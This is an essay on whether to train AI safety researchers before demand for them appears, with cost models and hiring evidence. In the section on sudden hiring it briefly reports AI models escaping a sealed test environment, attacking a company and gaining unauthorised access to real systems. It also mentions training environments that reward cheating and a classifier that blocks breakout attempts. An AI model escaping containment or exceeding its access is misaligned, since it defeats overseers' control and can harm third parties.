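# Training AI safety researchers ahead of demand: the surge-reserve argument

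## What is the surge-reserve argument, and what dispute does it answer?

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the work is experimental. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model, evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things such as cyberattacks, and AI control researchers design safeguards that should work even if the model tries to get round them. Others draft technical standards, write policy or advise governments. Employers in the field include AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, universities, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

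People usually enter AI safety research through a *fellowship*, a mentored research programme lasting a few months. One of the best known is MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars), which Stanford students started as a part-time project. Ryan Kidd, who has run it with Christian Smith since late 2022, described its methods in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). Each participant does a research project under a mentor. A month into the in-person phase, they submit a plan covering the threat the project addresses, how the results would help against it, and a schedule of outputs. Support staff hold one-to-one sessions to help participants who are stuck. Two months can be too short to tell who is promising, so MATS added a four-month extension. MATS mostly redirects people who already have technical training. The median participant in 2023 was a master's or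 doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

### More graduates than posts

Programmes like this now seem to train more people than the field has junior posts for. The size of the surplus is hard to estimate because all the figures are uncertain.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, estimates that the AI safety field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The 2025 figure is best read as a minimum, because the same guide reports that nearly 1,000 former students of a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. Unless BlueDot taught almost everyone in the field, either the field is much larger than a thousand or the two counts are based on different definitions of a safety job.

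*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring over roughly three years, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, but gives no source. 80,000 Hours cites a similar estimate of about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others from Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run such programmes. The agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are right, because Neav Topaz commented on drafts of both documents and the numbers may share an origin. Both figures also count completions, so anyone who completes more than one fellowship is counted more than once.

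Even so, the gap looks large. Growth of 3,000% in eight years, which is the guide's own figure, works out at a little over 50% a year. At that pace a field of 1,000 adds about 500 jobs in a year and a field of 2,000 adds about 1,000, senior posts included. Neither comes close to 2,000 graduates. (Against this, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, though MATS is unusually prestigious.)

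The often-quoted acceptance rates for fellowships are good evidence of interest and of a high bar, but weak evidence about how many capable people the programmes turn away. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships take fewer than 3% of applicants, citing its author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Such rates count applications, so someone who applies to eight programmes and gets into one adds seven rejections. Many of these programmes also accept fewer people than they have room for, which would be odd if thousands of obviously suitable candidates were applying.

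The job market is similar. 80,000 Hours reports that some posts draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Employers look hardest for people who can work without much supervision, because the field is short of supervisors. As a result, many newcomers struggle to enter the field while jobs that require more experience stay open.

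The complaint isn't new. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023) counted 28 entry-level research or engineering roles in the United States on the 80,000 Hours job board in May 2023, against roughly 65,000 computer science graduates a year. If 1% of those graduates wanted such a role, there would be 650 candidates for 28 jobs. The comparison is loose, because it sets the vacancies on one board at one moment against a whole year's graduates, and the 1% is only for illustration.

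### Three answers to the surplus

One answer is to train fewer people. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* describes an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" because rapid growth would dilute the quality of the field. Kidd replies that the leading AI companies went on to grow two- or threefold a year and didn't seem to worry about dilution. A newer case for restraint rests on the speed of AI progress. In the discussion under Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), a reader who expects very capable AI around 2028 guesses that perhaps half of those who take up the subject in the next year will permanently lag behind AI systems in research ability. That reader would already cut back on the earliest stages of recruitment. Others in the thread replied that newcomers do most of their good outside research, by helping people understand what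 is going on with AI.

Another answer is to train different people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* takes this view, arguing that new programmes are still worth starting provided they aim at more senior people or at gaps in existing programmes, such as information security, research management and operations. The 80,000 Hours guide gives the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship. It was also trying to hire someone to help run the fellowship at the time, and heard from only a few qualified people.

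The remaining answer, the surge-reserve argument, is to keep training people and treat the surplus as a *reserve*. These are people trained for AI safety work but not now employed in it, whom employers could hire if demand jumped.

The surge-reserve argument is easy to confuse with the simpler view that training is good value today. Bergal, who works on the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, holds that simpler view. Her team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and she argues that training and outreach reliably move talented people into useful careers. In a survey the team ran in 2023, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation the team had funded among the four biggest influences on their path. If she is right, there is little surplus of graduates to justify. Someone who makes the surge-reserve argument can accept that the surplus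 exists, and that many graduates will find no safety job this year or next, and still want the programmes to continue.

### The argument in six premises

Written out, the argument needs all of the following.

1. **A surge is likely enough to plan for.** A *surge* is a rise in demand for safety staff that is faster than anyone can train new people. It could come with *crunch time*, the months or few years in which the most consequential safety work is expected to happen. It could come from a wave of government hiring, or from AI systems that do research themselves and need *overseers*, people who direct, check and judge what the systems produce.
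2. **Training takes too long to begin once the surge arrives.** The quantity that matters is the *training lead time*, from the day someone starts training to their first useful work.
3. **Members of the reserve remain available.** The threat to this is *career drift*, the movement of trained people into other work, including work that makes AI systems more capable.
4. **They remain competent.** People lose abilities they don't use, which is *skill decay*. They can also forget nothing and find that methods or tools have moved on and left the skill worth less, which is *obsolescence*.
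5. **Employers can absorb them.** *Absorptive capacity* is the number of new people that organisations can supervise and use in a given period.
6. **No cheaper measure does the same job.** Keeping experienced people on retainer, for instance, might cost less than training newcomers who then wait.

The first two premises are linked because the time it takes to train a researcher determines which increases in demand count as a surge. If training takes three months, only a very abrupt jump in demand counts, and such jumps may be rare. If it takes five years, a couple of good years for fundraising would be enough. People who disagree about training time are therefore also disagreeing about how likely a surge is, whether or not they notice.

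Premises 3 and 4 together determine the *call-up yield*, the share of a reserve that turns up fit to work when called. At a yield of 30%, getting three hundred workers means paying to train a thousand. The yield presumably depends heavily on what people do while they wait. People in an *idle reserve* do no related work, while those in a *working reserve* have jobs that use and maintain the relevant skills. A security engineer at a bank and a graduate who now sells houses may both have finished the same fellowship, but it would be a mistake to count them equally.

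### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have set out all six premises together in print. The pieces have turned up separately over about five years.

The oldest piece dates from 2021, when some people in the field held that most alignment work (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) would happen in the last few years before AI became powerful enough to determine the outcome permanently. If so, the main job in 2021 was to prepare the people who would be working in those final years, or "crunch time". They would need access to the most capable models, prior knowledge of the relevant subjects, practice at working for short periods without regard to cost, and the ability to pick up new tools quickly. The piece supplies the idea of crunch time and implies that preparation has to come early, but it concerns a few hundred researchers and doesn't propose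 a pool of spare trainees. One response at the time stated the reserve argument in a couple of sentences, proposing a network of people for whom safety work wasn't yet the best use of their time but who would switch to it once someone declared crunch time. Another respondent asked who would declare it, and warned that arguing over the decision could use up much of the time available.

A year later, *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) focused on the lead-time premise. It imagines a local AI safety group that needs two years to develop good programmes, two more to scale them up and five to run them. Its members then need five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing effective research. The total is nineteen years, so the crunch for training comes long before the crunch for research. This hypothetical timeline is slow, and only five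 of its years are training lead time in the sense used here. Even those five drew objections. One commenter's impression was that many of the top safety researchers had been productive almost at once, or after a year or so. The discussion under Bergal's essay four years later contains a similar estimate of under a year in many cases, even for some university students. Leong wanted capable organisers to begin sooner, but did not discuss whether newcomers should wait around after training.

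Kidd's post of May 2023 directly answers the complaint that programmes like MATS produced "more aspiring alignment researchers than there are jobs or training pipelines". Kidd made four points in reply. MATS alumni had founded three teams or organisations that were themselves hiring. More organisations and funders were likely to enter the field, given the new public interest in AI. Some good researchers take longer than two months to show their quality. Alumni who go back to academia or industry still count as successes if they do more alignment-relevant work there, or "acquire skills for later hiring into alignment roles".

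That last half-sentence is the closest Kidd comes to the reserve argument, and it describes a working reserve. It is only an aside, though, and the reply relies mainly on steady growth in the number of employers, with no sudden jump. There is a hint of more in the discussion below the post, which describes MATS as having tried since the summer of 2022 to get as many lines of safety research going in parallel as was prudent. The reasoning was that this mattered more the shorter the time left, and that with decades available, slower and more careful growth would be wiser. That is a reason to want many researchers at work soon, but it isn't yet a reason to train people whom nobody will employ.

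A talk to the AI Alignment Network in Japan, which Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* dates to 13 June 2024, took a wider view. Kidd borrowed three futures from a report by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the first, private companies build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the second, governments take the project over and an arms race threatens. The third is a winter, with major advances delayed by more than ten years. Kidd also showed a chart that ranks scientific problems by how many researchers they took to solve. If AI safety is as hard as the Apollo programme, it might need around 90,000 scientists and engineers, and Kidd thought the field, then growing at 28% a year, was nowhere near that. (From a base of 1,000, growth of 28% a year takes about eighteen years to reach 90,000.)

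Kidd said at the time that he didn't wholly agree with the model behind the chart, and the figure shouldn't carry much weight. It also supports a far bigger field with far more jobs rather than a reserve, because a problem that needs 90,000 people needs them working on it. The three futures come closer to the reserve argument, since in the first two, companies or governments might suddenly want many more safety staff. But listeners have to make that connection themselves, and the third future is close to the worst case for a reserve, because its members would have to wait a decade or more.

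The fullest case for any kind of reserve addresses a narrower problem. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) asks how the US government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks of an AI-related national security crisis, such as the theft of a leading model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. Employing hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries would cost too much, and the people with the most current knowledge work at the technical frontier, mostly outside government. But even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, and the highest security clearances can take more than a year. LawAI therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear its members in advance and call them up for short stints. They would train together regularly and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists.

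The proposal for this corps explicitly addresses several of the six premises, especially availability and readiness. But the corps's members would be established professionals with jobs elsewhere, and the delay it is meant to remove is mostly paperwork. A fellowship graduate without a post might not qualify. If most of the surges worth fearing are of this type, the useful preparation is to clear and drill existing experts, and the number of fellowship places hardly matters.

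The newest piece is a short comment by another reader of Bergal's essay, who expects far more funding for AI safety very soon, from donors connected with Anthropic and from a public that is becoming aware of the risks. The commenter argues that the shortage will then be of people and projects to fund, and that training programmes should start at once because they take time to set up and produce results. The comment supplies the first two premises, a predicted surge and a lead time, but doesn't address what the trainees would live on, or what they would be doing, if the money came late.

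## When does training people early beat training them once demand appears?

A funder who wants more AI safety researchers during a surge can pay to train them now, or hold the money and start training when employers begin hiring in earnest. Training early gives researchers a head start, but waiting saves the money if no surge comes. A small model can estimate the value of that head start.

### How many people answer the call

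Suppose funders train *N* people for whom there are no posts yet. Each year a share *s* of the people still in the reserve stay in it, and the rest move into other careers. After *t* years the share still there is *s*ᵗ (at 80% a year, that is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% after two years). Everyone else has left, though some of them would come back for a safety job. Call the share of leavers who would return *q*. The number of people employers can actually reach is then

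*H* = *N* × [*s*ᵗ + (1 − *s*ᵗ) × *q*]

As an example with invented numbers, suppose funders train 1,000 people, 80% of the reserve stays each year, 30% of leavers would return, and the surge comes after two years. By then 640 people have stayed and 360 have left, of whom 108 come back, so *H* is 748.

At these rates the reserve shrinks quickly and then levels off. *H* is 860 after one year, 529 after five and 375 after ten, and it never falls below 300, because in the end nearly everyone has left and only the returners count. For a short wait the staying rate matters most. For a long one it's the willingness to return. (The finding that 80% of older MATS alumni went on to work on AI safety can't stand in for *s*. It describes people who mostly found jobs, and a reserve consists of people who didn't.)

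### What the head start is worth

When the surge begins, funders will presumably start training new people too. Those people will reach employers after the training lead time, *L*, and from then on employers can find additional researchers with or without the reserve. So the reserve adds work only during the first *L* years. A reserve member might stay in the job for a decade after being called up, but for most of that decade someone trained later could have done the job.

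Three other things reduce the gain. Employers may not have room for everyone, so the number who start work is whichever is smaller, *H* or the absorptive capacity *A*. People who have waited will have lost some ability, so each does only a fraction *k* of what a freshly trained person would do. And the surge may never come, so everything gets multiplied by its probability, *p*:

expected gain = *p* × min(*H*, *A*) × *k* × *L* researcher-years

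In the invented example, suppose *p* is 0.3, *k* is 0.7, *L* is one year, and training costs $50,000 a person. If employers can hire all 748, the expected gain is 0.3 × 748 × 0.7 × 1, or about 157 researcher-years. Training cost $50 million in total, so each expected researcher-year costs about $318,000.

That price covers only availability, and the employer still has to pay a salary. It makes sense to a funder who would pay $318,000 on top of salary for a year of one researcher's work that would otherwise be lost. The same formula gives the probability of a surge at which the reserve breaks even, which is about 48% if the funder values the extra year at $200,000 and a little under 10% at $1 million. Someone who thinks safety work in crunch time is enormously valuable can therefore favour a reserve even if they think a surge is fairly unlikely.

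This calculation somewhat understates the case for the reserve in two ways. It leaves out the savings from not training newcomers for posts that reserve members have already filled, which would be about $11 million in expectation and would lower the price to about $247,000. It also counts only the 0.3 chance of a surge at about the two-year mark. A surge in the first or fourth year would also draw on the reserve, and a fuller model would count every year.

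### How large a reserve is any use?

If employers can take only 200 people, the expected gain drops to 0.3 × 200 × 0.7 × 1, or 42 researcher-years. The funder has still spent $50 million, so each researcher-year costs about $1.19 million. A reserve of 267 people, 733 fewer, would have produced the same gain at the original price of about $318,000 per researcher-year, because about 200 of them would be available after two years.

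So absorptive capacity, rather than the number of people willing to train, sets the useful size of a reserve. That size is *A* divided by the share of trainees who can be reached when the surge comes (here 200 ÷ 0.748). A funder who wanted to keep 200 people reachable for a third year would need to train about 24 more, at a cost of $1.2 million.

Nobody knows *A* in advance. If it is equally likely to be 200 or 1,000, the 268th trainee is useful in only half of all surges, and each researcher-year gained by training more than 267 people costs twice as much, about $637,000. That might still be worth paying, but a funder could sensibly support a reserve of 267 people and no more.

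*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. If a field of 1,100 took on 200 newcomers at once, it would have one for every five or six existing staff, and with 748 it would have two for every three. The larger intake seems hard to absorb, given that MATS Research, after 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, described hiring as so selective that it shut out promising candidates.

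At the rate that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects for 2026, about 170 to 210 people finish a research fellowship in an average month. Filling 200 new posts would take roughly one month's graduates, or perhaps two months' because some people do several fellowships. As long as the programmes keep running at that rate, a stock of earlier graduates hardly matters in a small surge. It matters if the surge is large or if funders have closed the programmes before it happens.

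The formula understates the reserve's value because it treats *A* as a single intake. Suppose instead that employers can take on only 200 people every year, because each new arrival needs somebody's time. Without a reserve, the first year's places stay empty while newcomers train, and later hiring can't make up for them because the second year's places fill anyway. The field therefore stays 200 people smaller for as long as the surge lasts. Over a three-year surge, the 200 reserve members would each add three years, for an expected gain of 126 researcher-years instead of the simple formula's 42, and the price per expected researcher-year would fall to about $106,000. The reserve is still useful only up to the number of people employers can take on before the late trainees arrive.

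### Work done while waiting

The estimates so far are for an idle reserve, whose members produce nothing before the surge. Suppose instead that each member does $20,000 worth of useful safety work over the two years, in a related job or in spare time, that they wouldn't have done without the training. The net cost per person falls from $50,000 to $30,000, and if all 748 are absorbed, the cost per researcher-year falls from $318,000 to about $191,000. If the work also keeps them in practice, so that *k* is 0.9, the cost is about $149,000.

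Once the work people do while waiting is worth $50,000 each, it covers the full cost of the reserve. The funder then no longer needs to believe in a surge, and the case becomes Bergal's simpler one, that training is good value today. But most funders in this field think someone who spends the two years making AI systems more capable has done work of negative value, which should be added to the reserve's cost.

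### How long does training take?

There is little evidence on *L*, and the estimates differ by a factor of five or more. Leong's hypothetical timeline is at the long end, with five years. In the example with 748 people absorbed, an *L* of five years gives 785 researcher-years at about $64,000 each, which would make the reserve a bargain.

Bergal gave the shorter estimate, under a year in many cases, in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, posting as abergal. A reader had asked whether short AI timelines were a reason to do safety work directly instead of recruiting and training others. Bergal thought short timelines counted only against recruiting much younger people, such as high-school students. Another reader replied that some high-school students also take under a year.

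Bergal has seen far more of these careers than most people, so the estimate is useful. But it's an impression from someone who funds the programmes in question, and "in many cases" leaves out everyone who took longer or gave up. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal his impression was that each year the field is somewhat better off because of capacity-building done "that year or the previous year", which is compatible with the estimate.

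The career stories in the same essay show that the time needed to train a safety researcher depends heavily on when you start counting. Marius Hobbhahn got a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, in the first week of university in 2015. Hobbhahn then prepared for safety work by studying cognitive science and computer science, followed by a master's and most of a doctorate in machine learning. Hobbhahn began safety research on the side in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. That was about eight years after getting the book and about one year after starting safety research.

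Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, finished a degree in 2020 and spent a year in three safety internships. Nanda calls the first "kind of useless impact wise" and the second not particularly impactful, though good for learning real skills. Nanda's useful work came afterwards, at Anthropic. The fastest case is Max Nadeau, who had already learned practical machine learning at college. Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material for a machine-learning course at Redwood before helping to teach it, and then became an intern there. Bergal says these stories are cherry-picked, and all of them are about people for whom things went well.

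The year or less that Bergal describes seems to be the time needed to retrain someone who already has most of the skills, like the typical MATS participant. Universities have already taught those skills to the world's machine-learning graduates, who are in this sense a reserve that AI safety funders don't have to pay for. A surge could draw on them with perhaps a year's delay.

Lead times are longer for the people employers most want. Very few people learn to run a research team in a year, and Leong's five years may be about right for a research lead. It would be better to run the model separately for each kind of job. With the same invented numbers and an equal cost per person, a reserve of junior researchers costs five times as much per researcher-year as a reserve of people who take five years to train. Five years of training costs more than a fellowship, but it would have to cost five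 times as much per person before the advantage disappeared.

AI tools could shorten or lengthen *L*. One of Bergal's readers argued that newcomers don't need five years of research experience, especially now that models can fill gaps in their knowledge. The interviews by MATS Research instead suggest that automation raises the standard a human contributor has to meet. If late starters could never catch up with AI systems, *L* would be infinite and only people trained beforehand would be useful, though a reserve member who had spent two years in an unrelated job would probably have fallen behind too.

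Programmes also have a lead time, which is four years in Leong's timeline. A funder who closes a fellowship today and reopens it in a surge has to add some of that delay to *L*. This is a decent argument for keeping programmes open at a modest size, and it holds even if every graduate finds other work.

### Fast training helps late entrants and hurts the reserve

Bergal's reply should reassure anyone who worries that it's too late to train people, but it weakens the case for the reserve. If crunch time lasts two years, someone who starts training on the first day is useful for two years minus *L*, and the reserve's head start is *L*. Shortening *L* therefore makes late training more useful and reduces the advantage of training in advance by the same amount. The table uses the invented example and assumes all 748 people are absorbed.

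| Training lead time | Expected gain from the reserve | Price per researcher-year | Useful time left to a late trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39 researcher-years | $1.27 million | 21 months |
| 6 months | 79 | $637,000 | 18 months |
| 1 year | 157 | $318,000 | 12 months |
| 2 years | 314 | $159,000 | none |
| 5 years | 314 | $159,000 | none |

The last two rows are the same because a head start can't outlast the crunch. (If employers can take only a fixed number of people each year, a short lead time does its damage differently. Each reserve member still counts for the whole surge, but employers have room for fewer of them before the late trainees turn up.)

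Bergal's position is consistent, because she argues for training people who will mostly go straight into useful work. But it is hard to argue both that newcomers become useful within months and that the field must build up a reserve of them years ahead.

Warning time also reduces the advantage of training early. If the lead time is one year and funders see a surge coming six months ahead and act on it, training early gives a head start of only six months. With a year's warning, it gives none. A reserve therefore protects against surges that funders don't foresee, or foresee but don't act on.

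Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model that includes such a warning. They call it a fire alarm, a period in which funders know that artificial general intelligence is about to arrive and can spend what they have left. They guess that it would last about half a year. By their estimates, doubling spending during that period would speed up research by under 4%, compared with 23% in ordinary times. If training takes a year, people who start when the fire alarm begins would finish after it had ended.

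That sounds like support for a reserve, until one looks at their reasons. They think that only a few highly skilled researchers, perhaps inside the leading AI company, would have the information and tools to do anything useful. In that case *A* is tiny, and several hundred reserve members would be stuck outside with the late trainees. (The numbers are rough. Cook reports spending at least five minutes on each estimate, and sometimes no more.)

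A second model in the same work more closely represents the choice between preparing and acting. A funder has a stock of capacity, which includes people, skills and trust, and can let it grow or use it up on work that helps immediately. Cook and Corlouer call using it up "crunching". In the model, the best plan is to do most of the crunching around the time AGI is likely to arrive. Until then, the funder should use 5 to 10% of capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and no more than about 3% a year if it is 2040 or 2050.

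This result doesn't carry over to an idle reserve, although it looks like a strong argument for preparing early. Capacity in the model grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%, while the reserve in the example loses about 13% of its reachable people in a year. Trained people add to capacity when they have jobs, do research and bring in others, but the reserve shrinks while they wait.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord had reached a similar view without the equations. He argued that education and movement building are worth more when they come early, because the benefits have longer to build up, and that work on specific problems is worth more later, when people can see the problems better. His argument about education covers only lasting improvements that need little upkeep. In the model's terms, *k* has to stay high without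 much further spending, which may well not happen with a fellowship in this year's research methods.

In 2014, Ord advised concentrating on growth and self-improvement for about a decade, which has now passed, and on specific research after that. Surveyed experts at the time gave 2040 as their median date for roughly human-level AI. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with Ord in August 2026, gives Ord's current median for transformative AI as 2038. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* reports an 80% range of 3 to 100 years from Ord's essay for Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

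A range that wide is awkward for a reserve. If the surge came only in 2038, twelve years after training, about 348 of the example's 1,000 people would remain, and each researcher-year would cost around $684,000 even if nobody's skills had faded any further. Ord advises governments to hedge against early AI while also building things that may take many years. For training, that would mean starting now with the people who take longest to train, such as research leads, and teaching them skills that will last. A three-month course in current tools can wait for the signal, as long as someone can still run it.

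## How suddenly could companies, funders and governments start hiring?

The model depends on *p*, the probability that demand will jump, but the field is too young to have a long record from which to estimate it. Two disclosures in 2026 offer a rough test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that makes machine-learning tools. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems without permission in three incidents. If alarm about AI quickly leads to jobs, employers should have started hiring that summer and autumn.

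Alarm about AI can grow without anyone raising a budget, and employers with bigger budgets may spend the money on computers, contractors or senior staff. Fellowship graduates in the reserve benefit only from vacancies they could fill.

### Anthropic moved the staff it had

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the most detailed account of a company quickly finding people for safety work. In early April, Anthropic's security team took charge of a company-wide push to strengthen defences, because the company had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its protection. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were running autonomous agents on a scale that older monitoring couldn't handle. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training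 to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

So the push began almost four months before Anthropic reported its incidents and wasn't a response to them. The response Anthropic describes was mostly technical. The company paused some tests, built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to break out and alerts a human, and moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It also planned to work with METR, an independent evaluator, on a review. Anthropic mentions no recruiting in either case, but companies don't normally discuss vacancies in a post about security, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't recruit.

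The April push fits half of the surge-reserve argument well. It lasted two or three months, about as long as a fellowship, so nobody who started training in April could have helped much. The work needed people who already had the skills, but Anthropic already employed them. Its product engineers knew the company's systems and could start without a hiring process. Moving them to this work delayed new features. A large technology company has this kind of reserve in its other departments, and safety funders don't pay for it.

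Anthropic dealt with another shortage by slowing down. During reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks in training environments, some of which accidentally reward cheating. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than people could filter out or fix the faulty ones. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process, and told the people who had made the environments to test and repair them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use.

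This was a real shortage of human reviewers, and it didn't have to produce a single vacancy. A company can review more slowly, borrow people from elsewhere or cut the amount there is to review. (It can't do this forever. A month's freeze costs much less than a year's, and a company that expects the shortage to last has a better reason to recruit.)

There is also some evidence of recruiting. In July 2026, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, listed the company as hiring 32 safety and security specialists to stop people using its models for purposes such as nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and financial fraud. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so the number may be wrong. If it is right, Anthropic was looking for about one new specialist for every five engineers it had moved in the spring. The kinds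 of misuse listed suggest that it wanted people who know about weapons or crime, which few fellowships teach.

Anthropic had recently introduced stricter protections against misuse when it published a 2025 recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. It wanted people with a strong machine-learning background, at several levels of seniority, and the post said "No specific safety experience needed." A newcomer to the field could apply, but so could every capable machine-learning engineer in San Francisco or New York. An enormous reserve already exists for jobs like these. A fellowship helps only if it makes its graduates better at machine learning or leads people to apply who would have gone elsewhere.

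Outside evaluators might need more junior staff. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a longer procedure. It asks testers to check the test environment before each evaluation and have the model try to break out of it under close human supervision. It also asks them to confirm that the tasks can be solved, and to monitor every run so that a person can step in. These steps add work to each test, and a recent fellowship graduate could plausibly do a good part of it.

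It is less clear whether anyone will pay for this work. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit these firms' access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator that could lose its access next year would take a risk by hiring many permanent staff this year.

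### In Washington, concern has outrun the budget

The US government's main body for testing advanced AI began as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, recently, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department.

At a House hearing in the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representative Jay Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, whether the centre had enough money. Kratsios agreed it could use more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte is sponsoring a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, but thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He had proposed the larger figure in committee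 a month before the hearing, and the committee's senior Democrat would have supported him, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the centre would need. By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Associated Press still gave the $10 million figure in November, so more than three months after the July disclosures the budget had not grown, even though both parties, the White House and the industry's best-known company had all supported increasing it.

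Even a large budget increase would create fewer jobs than one might expect. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) put the centre's staff at slightly over 20 in late 2025. Its $10 million in funding works out at a little under $500,000 per person, including non-staff costs. At the same ratio, raising that to $20 million would add about 20 posts, and raising it to $100 million would add about 180. Obernolte's larger figure would provide work for about one month's fellowship graduates at the rate projected for 2026, and only if the centre hired nobody more senior.

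The centre has meanwhile lost two directors. Collin Burns lost the job in April within days of starting. Chris Fall took over and resigned about three months later, and NIST's own director now fills in. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays the *Washington Post*'s explanation that Burns was removed because the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. This is a single case at the top of an agency, and a junior evaluator might have no trouble. Still, it is awkward for a reserve whose members work while they wait, because the leading AI companies are the obvious place to keep relevant skills fresh, and a government could turn people away for having worked there.

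The White House also turned to existing government staff when it wanted more AI expertise of its own. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there in October. If the centre was still about the size it had been a year earlier, those three made up roughly a seventh of its staff.

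The centre does advertise posts, such as CAISI's 2026 vacancy for a *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, who would design and run evaluations of American and foreign AI systems, carry out machine-learning experiments, build the software for them and brief officials. Most technical fellowship graduates would qualify on paper, because the IT-related experience required can be unpaid or come from intensive training. The duties are much more demanding than the formal requirements, since the person has to take projects from defining the problem to delivery, alone or leading a team.

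The advertisement also mentions a "severe shortage of candidates", which is largely a legal formula. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, an agency may use a faster procedure called direct hire when it has a critical need or a severe shortage of candidates. The phrase therefore isn't evidence of how many good people applied, and it is compatible with a surplus of trained people. Kratsios gave a more informative reason for the difficulty at the hearing when he said that people who can test advanced models would easily earn more in the private sector. He would like to recruit them for "tours of duty". The reserve has an advantage here, because a graduate without a safety job would give up much less pay by joining the government than a researcher at OpenAI would.

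### The Super Intelligence Force is a committee

In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, among others. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that the force is not a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's role, which means early February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

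Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the Force's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents under existing authorities. This does not create any jobs for researchers.

Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, among the Force's leaders, and his appointment could matter for hiring. His office can create a special hiring authority for AI security specialists without waiting for Congress, and the Institute for Law & AI and its co-authors had recommended this a year earlier. His membership isn't evidence that the Force plans to create one. But if the February report proposes a new authority with funding, a government hiring surge will be more likely.

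### Whom could a government call in a crisis?

That recommendation comes from *Building AI surge capacity*, the November 2025 study that proposed a national AI reserve corps. Its six authors, from LawAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, interviewed current and former US officials and consulted outside experts. They don't expect the wave of permanent government jobs described in the surge-reserve argument, because they think the federal drive to cut staff makes it unlikely that the government will permanently hire the people it needs in the foreseeable future.

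In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security recruited roughly 50 people for an AI Corps in a hiring sprint. By the time of the study, a number of them had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave. Governments can evidently recruit dozens of technical people quickly, but a new administration can undo much of that within a year or so, and reserve members who joined such a programme might soon be back in the reserve.

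Officials reported that agencies were short of AI staff, especially people who also understand biology or cybersecurity. Hiring managers often can't judge AI skills and fall back on traditional credentials. Nobody in government has a full list of AI security specialists with clearances, so agencies could compete for the same few people in an emergency. Even after an offer, new hires normally wait a few weeks for a computer, a badge and access to the right systems.

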